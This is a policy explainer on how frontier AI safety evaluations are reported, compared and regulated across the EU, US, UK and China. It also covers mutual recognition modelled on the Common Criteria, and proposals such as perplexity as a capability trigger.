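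*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, finds no established norms for when to revise or retire one. Two laboratories may therefore use different versions of a test under the same name. The study also finds that companies rely heavily on internal tests that they rarely share, so outsiders can't compare those results.

### Common reporting formats

A common reporting format helps readers find out why two scores differ. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a mismatch that took a long investigation to explain. The scores came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and collects answers. Every Eval Ever, a shared format and database for test results, is meant to make such differences visible from the start.

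Evaluation Cards combine records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and trace each score to the exact test that produced it. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a particular version of that benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of the results in the cards lacked at least one basic setting that a tester would need to repeat them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of the relevant fields and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%. Some settings may have been in the original reports but omitted when the results were added to the database, but a reader who relies on the database still can't see them.

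Other formats cover the people behind a test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes reporting six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. It also found that most of the existing reports it examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

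A reporting format can remove some disagreements between two tests if the report includes all of the model's answers, because readers can then calculate the average or pass@*k* themselves, or have a different judge re-mark them. With only a headline score and a list of settings, readers can explain a difference but not correct for it.

### Grading against reference models

Another remedy is to run one or more reference models through the same test and grade the new model by comparison. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this in AILuminate, its benchmark for unsafe responses. Suppose a strict judge marks 2% of the new model's responses and 4% of the reference model's as unsafe, while a lenient judge marks 1% and 2%. The raw scores differ between judges, but both find that the new model gives unsafe responses half as often as the reference model.

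This works only if the judges' errors change both models' rates by the same factor. If the true rates are 10% for the new model and 20% for the reference, the judge who is wrong 18% of the time in either direction reports 24% and 31%, a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.5. With the judge who is wrong 28% of the time, the ratio is 0.88. The two laboratories' results are now closer to each other, but both understate the difference between the models.

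Comparing a model with a reference adds the uncertainty of the reference score. If the new model produces 20 unsafe responses out of 1,000 and the reference produces 40 out of 1,000, the ratio is 0.5. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.3 to 0.85 if the two counts are independent.

| Cause of disagreement | Full reports in a common format | Reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and settings | Reveal it | Reduce it if the change affects both models alike |
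| Number of attempts | Remove it if they include every attempt | Reduce it |
| Scoring rules and AI judges | Remove it if readers can mark the answers again | Reduce it if the judge treats both models alike |
| Language | Reveal it | Reduce it if both models get worse to the same extent |
| Too few questions | Reveal it through a confidence interval | Can make it worse |
| Leaked questions | Reveal it only if the tester knows of the leak | Don't help if only one model has seen them |
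| Model or whole system | Reveal it | Don't help |

A relative grade also depends on how safe the reference model is. A model that gives half as many unsafe responses as a poor reference may still be unacceptable. If the organisers replace the reference with a safer model, every other model's grade can fall even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run the tests that companies now run themselves. Each organisation would use one standard setup for every model, and could publish a second score with the company's preferred tools. This would remove most differences in settings and scoring, but not the effects of leaked questions or small samples. The post compares the proposal to Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly, but it documents the changes and marks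 ratings from different periods as not comparable.

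## How do the requirements of the EU, the US, the UK and China differ?

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks, and it can fine those that don't. China requires a safety assessment before a generative AI service opens to the public, but the assessment mostly covers the content the service produces. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises, although California can fine developers that break their own published safety plans. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models when their developers agree. A developer operating in all four places could reuse much of its paperwork but would have to repeat or redesign many of its tests.

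| December 2026 | What needs evaluation | Who evaluates | Against what | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The Code of Practice, until European standards exist | Binding, with fines |
| US, federal | Model safety, especially unexpected access to computer systems | An internal team and an external auditor | Each company's own minimum standards | Voluntary |
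| US, California | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | The developer | Its own published framework | Binding, with fines |
| UK | Nothing specific to frontier models | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | The institute's own methods | None |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | The provider or an assessor it hires, with review by the regulator | National standards, mainly on content and data | Binding before launch |

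### The EU

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The strictest rules for models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Act uses as a rough sign of "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

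The Act doesn't explain how to run the tests, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory writes a safety framework, evaluates each model before release and sends the AI Office a report on the model. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

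*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) calls the Code a bridge until formal standards arrive. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. They sped up their procedures in October 2025 and aimed to publish by late 2026. These standards mainly cover high-risk uses, so they won't settle how to test a frontier model.

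Late standards have also delayed part of the law. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some European organisations at a 2026 summit on AI standards argued they couldn't comply without the promised standards. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed to link the start dates to the readiness of the standards, but the final dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

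### The US

No federal law requires safety tests of frontier models. The main public commitment is the White House accord of September 2026, which has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the headline of Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) calls it "morally binding". On 3 December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to these dates:

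- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so one could meet this commitment by requiring a person to approve every action outside a test environment, and another by only reviewing the logs each week. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating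 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

The government also does its own testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is industry's main contact for voluntary tests. A June 2026 executive order added early government access to frontier models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The government also calls this access voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is "voluntary" in name only, because the administration used export controls that same month to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. That decision shows that a US developer can meet every published requirement and still lose permission to offer a model.

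California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards in it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must follow their own framework, but the law doesn't set its capability thresholds. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

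Future federal rules could go further. OpenAI has proposed a federal law with severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the necessary methods, including ways to measure loss of control, and the certified assessors don't exist yet. It expects both to take several years to develop.

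### The UK

The UK's institute has more than 100 technical specialists and has tested over 30 frontier models. According to the think tank CEPA, it found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before release that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to give the institute access to models before release. But it can't compel them to, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit one of its models.

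The government responded by working with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access, the AI minister told Parliament on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute now has to keep developers' goodwill as calls for regulation grow, which *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes as "treading a delicate path".

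A committee of MPs wants a firmer basis. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found ten gaps in the UK's rules. Several concern evaluation directly:

- The law doesn't define acceptable risk or give the government a right of access to models.
- Nobody has to verify a developer's safety claims independently.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents.
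- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee also noted that, even with better access, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act if the institute judges a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention. Enforcement would still be difficult, since US and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction build most of the leading models.

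Other laws apply to some uses of AI, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating it. The UK government hasn't committed to a general AI law. In a September letter to the MPs' committee, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. He has since said that ministers may strengthen a cybersecurity bill before Parliament, for example so that near misses involving AI come to light.

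### China

China has binding rules for public services and voluntary documents for the wider risks. Before a generative AI service opens to the public, its provider must complete a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities. The provider must also label AI-generated content. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set a pass mark for the assessment of at least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 or more. Its list of unacceptable content begins with anything that violates "core socialist values". A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

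The national governance framework is broader and not binding. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) recommends grading AI systems by risk, testing them accordingly, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, for which it gives no number. Its list of risks includes biased output, leaked data, "cognitive warfare", help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. A second version, released in September 2025, gave more attention to loss of control.

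In July 2025, a technical committee of China's industry ministry published a guide to AI safety standards for the sectors the ministry oversees. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a state research institute, the guide sets out how the future standards will be organized. Because it is a plan for writing standards, a company can't use it to show that a model is safe.

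CAICT also drafted the AI Safety Commitments, which an industry alliance released in December 2024. They resemble the frontier safety commitments that companies made in Seoul earlier that year. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices, such as red-teaming methods and emergency plans, under six headings: risk management, model security, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier safety research. These disclosures are useful evidence about company practices, but CAICT suggests that further testing could help confirm them.

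The Chinese institute CAICT says the industry has no agreed testing methods, datasets or metrics, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. CAICT has an interest in promoting a common benchmark, since it has built a safety benchmark with more than 30 partners that includes over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. But if two Chinese laboratories can't compare their results, a regulator in Brussels can't treat either laboratory's result as the standard Chinese assessment of a model.

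### One model in four jurisdictions

Suppose Larchfield, the invented developer, is a large Californian company that has signed the EU's Code and joined the White House accord. Its new model, Tern, took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, so both EU and Californian rules cover it. If training had taken 5 × 10²⁵, only the EU's rules would. Larchfield wants to release Tern in the EU, the US, the UK and China. The Chinese release is hypothetical because leading US developers don't offer their models there.

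| Larchfield already has | EU | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reuse it, after checking that it covers the Code's four risks | Publish it under SB 53 | Optional background for the institute | Reuse parts in a voluntary disclosure |
| Tests for help with biological weapons and hacking | Reuse them if the methods and settings are clear | Publish a summary under SB 53 | The institute runs its own | Of little use for the launch assessment |
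| A report from an outside auditor | Reuse it if the auditor was independent and tested the relevant risks | Reuse it under the accord | Optional background | No formal role |
| A plan for reporting incidents | Rewrite it for deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Rewrite it for 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No frontier AI deadline | Rewrite it for Chinese cybersecurity rules |
| No test of political content in Chinese | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needs a new test |

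Larchfield can most easily reuse its descriptions of Tern and of its own procedures, writing most of them once and rearranging them for each authority. The versions will still differ in what they reveal, because the AI Office receives a confidential report while California requires a public one with limited redactions.

The tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to reuse. If Larchfield recorded the model version, the level of access, the elicitation and the statistics, the AI Office could judge whether the existing tests were good enough. Without those details, it would need new tests. Christoph wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of these details so that regulators elsewhere can read it too. Otherwise, a company serving five jurisdictions might have to prepare five different packages.

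The UK's institute would want to run its own tests however good Larchfield's were, because its purpose is to provide an independent check. The Chinese launch assessment needs a different test, so Larchfield would have to write or obtain thousands of questions in Chinese. It couldn't translate its English results because they measure something else.

### Different harms and one Chinese word

If Tern refused every request for help with a pathogen but readily criticised the Chinese government, it would do well on California's main concern but could fail the Chinese launch assessment. Another model might avoid all political topics and still explain how to grow a pathogen. Both developers could report "safety scores", but neither score would help a regulator concerned with the other harm.

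California's SB 53 and the EU's Code both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and all three appear in China's governance framework. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A voice-cloning tool that defrauds thousands of pensioners of $10 million would fall far below this threshold.

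Translation hides some of these differences. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety often means preventing accidents and security means stopping attackers, so a translator has to choose one word or use both. The English text of TC260's framework has "Safety" in its title and a section on "safety and security risks", and it refers to "national security" and "ideological security". CAICT's AI Safety Commitments appear as "security and safety" commitments in their web address.

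Chinese normally uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", so an English reader who sees a Chinese company's *anquan* score may expect a measure of catastrophic risk when the test was mostly about data protection or banned content. Chinese readers can also miss a distinction made in English. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, CAICT had to print the English names in its report to show the change.

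English usage isn't consistent either. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the UK government has defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI "whether accidental or deliberate". That definition includes stopping a terrorist from misusing a model. In any language, the best way to avoid confusion is to ignore the label and check which harms the test covered.

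### What meeting a standard achieves

Suppose ISO and IEC agreed on a method for testing whether a model's safeguards prevent help with biological weapons, including a pass mark, and Tern passed. The legal result would depend on where Larchfield used it:

- **EU:** the pass would have a special legal effect only if the European bodies adopted the standard and the Commission formally recognised it. Regulators would then presume that Tern met the duties the standard covered, though they could still challenge this with evidence.
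- **California:** Larchfield could commit to the standard in its framework. A later failure to follow it could lead to a fine.
- **Federal accord:** Larchfield could choose it as one of its internal standards, with no legal penalty for dropping it.
- **UK:** no frontier AI law would give the pass any effect.
- **China:** the national standards body could adopt it, but a regulator or law would have to require it before it became binding.

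The same certificate could therefore protect Larchfield in one place, create a legal risk in another and do nothing in a third. A developer has good reason to pay for a European standard that makes compliance easier to prove, but its lawyers may advise against promising in California to follow it.

### Tests that governments keep secret

The US has used classified benchmarking since June 2026, so outsiders can't check whether its tests are sound or whether it treats companies equally. Governments do have good reasons to keep dangerous details and some test questions private.

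This also prevents reuse. If classified testing found that Tern could break into a power company's network, Larchfield might be unable to include the details in its report to the AI Office. The EU would then rely on the weaker, public part of the evidence. CEPA reports that governments don't want to depend on classified US assessments any more than on companies' own claims. The UK is better placed than most because it already shares intelligence with the US.

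Congress has a similar problem. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because lawmakers need it to write their own rules. A government could address much of this complaint without helping attackers by publishing which harms it tests for, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal, while keeping its test questions secret.

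### What ISO/IEC standards can share

The US, the UK, China and many EU countries take part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. ISO and IEC standards can give these countries common terms, similar risk management procedures and common ways to document tests. For example, if Larchfield runs an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, it can show the same records of staff training and internal audits everywhere.

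Following the same procedures doesn't produce the same safety limits. White reports that Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, told the 2026 summit that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not "how to measure good". CAICT similarly complains that although ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework both call for risk assessment, developers find their abstract principles hard to put into practice.

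International standards may also serve a different purpose from a particular law. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as effects on people. The AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, so the European committee has been writing a separate quality-management standard for it. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have done some of the work the Act requires, but can't assume it complies with the Act.

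### What mapping tables conceal

Companies often use mapping tables, or crosswalks, to match the requirements of one framework with those of another. NIST has published several for its own framework. Crosswalks save time by showing where a company can reuse a document, but the requirements they match can still differ greatly.

| The table matches | But it conceals |
|---|---|
| Outside assessment in the EU's Code and the White House accord | The Code links the assessment to a model's severe risks, while the accord has no deadline for finishing an audit |
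| Risk thresholds in the EU's Code and SB 53 | Developers set their own thresholds under both |
| Safety testing in SB 53 and China's launch rules | One concerns catastrophes and the other mostly content |
| Published practices in SB 53 and China's AI Safety Commitments | California can fine a company for breaking its framework, while the Commitments are voluntary |

A mapping table can also go out of date without anyone noticing. CAICT's January 2026 report describes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as having four risk levels and covering persuasion, but those are features of the first version, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. A Chinese company that used this summary to match its own levels with OpenAI's would match one of them to "medium", a level that no longer existed.

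A table can easily fix some of these problems by giving the version and date of each document, marking each match as full or partial, and showing who checks each requirement and what happens if a company doesn't meet it. With those additions, Larchfield's lawyers could see that its outside audit might count towards two sets of requirements, and that only the EU could fine it if the audit was inadequate.

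## Could an assessment made in one country count in another?

No agreement yet appears to oblige any country to accept another's safety assessment of a frontier model. A mutual recognition agreement, under which one country accepts assessments carried out in another, has existed for computer security products since 1998, though its members later narrowed what they would accept. Countries could start sharing AI test results fairly soon, but accepting another country's judgment that a model is safe would take much longer.

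Recognizing assessments from other countries would save money and effort. If five countries required separate AAL-1 assessments at $300,000 to $600,000 each, a developer would pay $1.5 million to $3 million and have to give five teams access to its model.

### What recognition requires

Suppose a Canadian laboratory tests Larchfield's model Tern, and Japan wants to rely on the result. Japan would need:

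- A shared method. Both countries must agree on what to test, how hard to try and how to score the answers.
- Accredited laboratories. A national body checks that a laboratory is competent, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025.
- Peer checks. Experts from Japan and other members regularly examine how Canada supervises its laboratories.
- Trust in the regulator. Japan must believe that Canada would act on a bad result, even if the developer were Canadian and important to its economy.

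Written procedures can supply most of this, but not trust, which takes years to build. For frontier AI, even the shared method is incomplete, because the Network's members have agreed only on general principles and guidance for simple automated tests.

Countries can recognize each other's assessments even if their laws differ. For example, Japan could accept Canada's finding that Tern's filters stopped 98% of attacks but still refuse the model if Japanese law required 99%.

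### The Common Criteria

By the early 1990s, the US, Canada and several European countries had separate standards for evaluating computer security. A company selling a firewall to several governments could have to get it evaluated more than once. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US merged these standards into the Common Criteria, which is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. In 1998, all of these countries except the Netherlands signed an arrangement to recognize each other's evaluations. The Netherlands and eight other countries had joined by the end of 2000.

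To start an evaluation, the developer writes a Security Target, a document that lists the product's security functions and the conditions under which they should work. The developer can base it on a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. An accredited commercial laboratory then tests the developer's claims. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

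The depth of the evaluation has seven levels, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). ISO defines them in part 5 of the standard.

| Level | Name | Accepted under the worldwide arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Yes |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Yes |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | In the 2000 version, but no longer on the level alone |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | In the 2000 version, but no longer on the level alone |
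| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | No |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | No |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | No |

A higher EAL means evaluators checked the developer's claims more thoroughly. Like an AI Assurance Level, an EAL grades the assessment, so an EAL4 product isn't necessarily more secure than an EAL2 product.

Countries can join the Common Criteria arrangement without running their own evaluations, as "certificate consuming" members that accept certificates but don't issue them. Cyprus became one in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Since 2019, the UK has also accepted certificates without issuing them. A similar arrangement might be useful to many countries that want to regulate frontier models but can't afford a large testing institute.

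An earlier text of the arrangement, published by Common Criteria, also let a member country reject a certificate when the product would protect classified information.

### Why members narrowed the arrangement

Basic evaluations are easier to repeat than deep ones. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a firewall blocks the traffic its maker says it blocks. At higher levels, evaluators also judge the design and search harder for weaknesses, so more depends on their skill. Evaluations at EAL5 and above also tend to involve the host government's security requirements, and in the US, National Security Agency experts join at that level. Few governments want to rely on a foreign intelligence service's opinion of a product they will use.

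Companies also had complaints. In 2007 critics of the American scheme said that an evaluation often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly examined paperwork, and generally ended after the product was obsolete.

In 2012 most members backed a plan that gave up some depth of evaluation to get results they could compare. They would accept certificates on their level alone only up to EAL2, and rely more on detailed requirements for each type of product. The new arrangement took effect in September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), it covers certificates up to EAL2, with or without an added check on how the developer fixes flaws. It also covers evaluations that strictly follow a "collaborative" Protection Profile, which is written by international groups of experts.

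Members of a smaller European agreement, SOG-IS (2010), have typically recognised higher evaluation levels than the worldwide arrangement does. The agreement has an annex on "technical domains", of which smart cards are the best known. A few countries with similar institutions and long experience of one technology could trust each other's deeper evaluations, and AI agreements might also work best if they start small.

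### How a mistake spreads

A flaw called ROCA, found in 2017, made the encryption keys from some certified smart-card chips much easier to break. The chips' Security Target, the document that sets out a product's security claims, said they generated keys with a standard algorithm, but they used the manufacturer's own unpublished one. A German laboratory had approved the chips, and the German certification authority had issued certificates that other countries accepted. Estonia's national identity cards were among the products affected.

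Neither the German nor the French authority revoked its certificates for the affected products. The German authority argued that it could withdraw only certificates it had issued under a misconception, for example because the evidence was wrong. A certificate could therefore remain valid after it was widely known that its security claims no longer held.

Recognition removes the second assessment that might have caught such a mistake. Suppose laboratories in five countries each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in Tern. If they test separately and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If four countries accept the fifth's result without testing, the chance is 20%. Real laboratories tend to make similar mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. But countries that recognise each other's work could use part of the savings to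 run different tests instead of repeating the same one.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the Common Criteria system would suit AI. One organisation could test a model and another could review the work. A Protection Profile for safeguards against biological misuse could specify the types of attack, the number of attempts and the minimum effort. Countries could also keep an exception for national security.

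Frequent changes are the biggest obstacle. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one setup. Microsoft had several versions of Windows certified at EAL4 with additions, but the certified setup left out later security patches. A customer who installed them was no longer running the exact system the laboratory had evaluated. The evaluation also assumed that every connected system was under the same management, which is unrealistic for a computer on the internet.

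A certificate for an AI model would quickly go out of date. By the time a long evaluation ends, the developer may already have released a successor. The developer can also change the filters or instructions around a model at any time. A workable scheme would need quick re-tests after important changes and an expiry date on every certificate. The scheme's members would have to agree on which changes are important, which is hard because a small change in training can affect behaviour that nobody thought to test.

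A firewall also comes with a list of functions to check, but a general-purpose model doesn't, and the most important tests are for abilities that its developer didn't intend. Some of those tests contain dangerous biological or cyber information, so governments can't send them to every member's laboratories.

For these reasons, countries would do better to start by recognising each other's laboratories and complete test records. Japan could use the Canadian laboratory's transcripts, check the settings and reach its own verdict on Tern. It would avoid repeating most of the tests and would not have to trust Canada's judgement about acceptable risk.

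### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries already have a common questionnaire for AI developers, which grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process they began in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched the questionnaire in February 2025. Developers volunteer to explain, for example, how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. That April, the OECD published answers from the first 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller organisations.

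The shared questions make it easy to find what each company says on a topic. Comparing the answers is harder, because companies write them in their own words and the first reports varied widely in length and detail. A reader may learn that two developers use red-teaming but not whose model withstood the stronger attack. The framework helps companies exchange practices, but the answers contain too little test evidence for a regulator to recognise them as an assessment.

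### OpenAI's standards that are not licences

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led global AI body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July its chief executive suggested a US-led forum that would give countries and companies access to the technology if they follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

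The September proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, concentrates on technical standards. It wants the US to lead other countries in writing them for frontier models, including models that help build their own successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects the standards could cover:

- how to measure automated AI research, including how much of it happens inside a company
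- how people should oversee that research, and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and national industry bodies would run the process, building on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI compares this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

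The proposal fits well with the first requirement for recognition, a shared method. Common severity levels would be especially useful, since one country might otherwise rate an incident as minor while another rates it as serious. In aviation, however, countries can rely on each other's aircraft certificates because regulators have spent decades approving designs and inspecting each other's systems. A voluntary standard for counting automated research wouldn't create that kind of trust by itself.

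The federal law that OpenAI wants would be binding, so a standard could be voluntary internationally but compulsory in the US if Congress adopted it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's policy chief, Lehane (2026), also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

Another project aims to address the missing laboratories. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check, so that institutions in different countries can reuse the evidence. If this works, assessors would have something close to a Protection Profile, though governments would still have to decide which assessors to trust.

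### Perplexity as a common measure

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a single number for comparing progress between developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text that it hasn't seen. (The search company of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. To score the model, a tester takes the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next and averages the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

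log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

The German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity scores on a set of its internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. The recent model also solved long-open mathematics problems, although this gain in probability looks small.

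Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful as models reach the top scores, while perplexity has been a consistent measure for years and improvements in it have reliably come before new abilities. He expects important new abilities at perplexity scores between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits until methods for understanding and monitoring models reach a specified milestone.

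Developers can't compare their scores unless they use the same test text. Some text is easier to predict, so a model may score well on computer code and worse on poetry. OpenAI's scores come from tests on its private code, so Google or Anthropic can't compare their scores with OpenAI's.

Scores per token are also hard to compare between developers, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 900 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,125, they score 0.90 and 0.80. On OpenAI's scale, that difference would look like a large advance. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models a score of 0.225.

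An independent body could choose a shared text, keep it secret, replace it regularly and measure every model's perplexity per character. This is much easier than agreeing on a bioweapons test.

Perplexity covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason through problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post broadly in favour of the idea, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

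Perplexity also can't show whether a model is safe to release. Tern and a competitor's model could both score 0.76 even if only Tern's filters were easy to get past. A country that accepted the score from abroad would know roughly how strong the underlying model was, but nothing about its safeguards.

Perplexity is best used as a trigger for closer testing, which is how EU and Californian law use training computation. One METR employee quoted in the blog post, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better trigger than computation because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

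### Safety checks at successive thresholds

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

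Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes a little too far, because a developer that accepted the principle would have to show others some evidence before continuing. Without a numerical limit or anyone to check compliance, though, each developer could decide that its own evidence was enough.

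These checks would also be among the hardest for other countries to recognise, because deciding whether safeguards are "sufficient" means deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Common Criteria countries did not agree to accept each other's most thorough evaluations, even for firewalls and smart cards.

### Microsoft and the five-step roadmap

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) comes closest to describing mutual recognition. It asks governments to agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and to run joint tests. They could then recognise credible assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". Microsoft also wants government testing before release to be compulsory for the most advanced models, whereas OpenAI's international standards would leave that decision to each country.

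Countries might struggle to agree on whether their assessment methods are equivalent. If Canada allows 10 attempts at a hacking task and Japan allows 50, someone has to decide whether the methods are close enough. Joint tests would help, because both countries could test the same model and see how often they reach different verdicts. Companies that develop AI and sell it around the world, whether small or as large as Microsoft, would benefit from fewer repeated tests.

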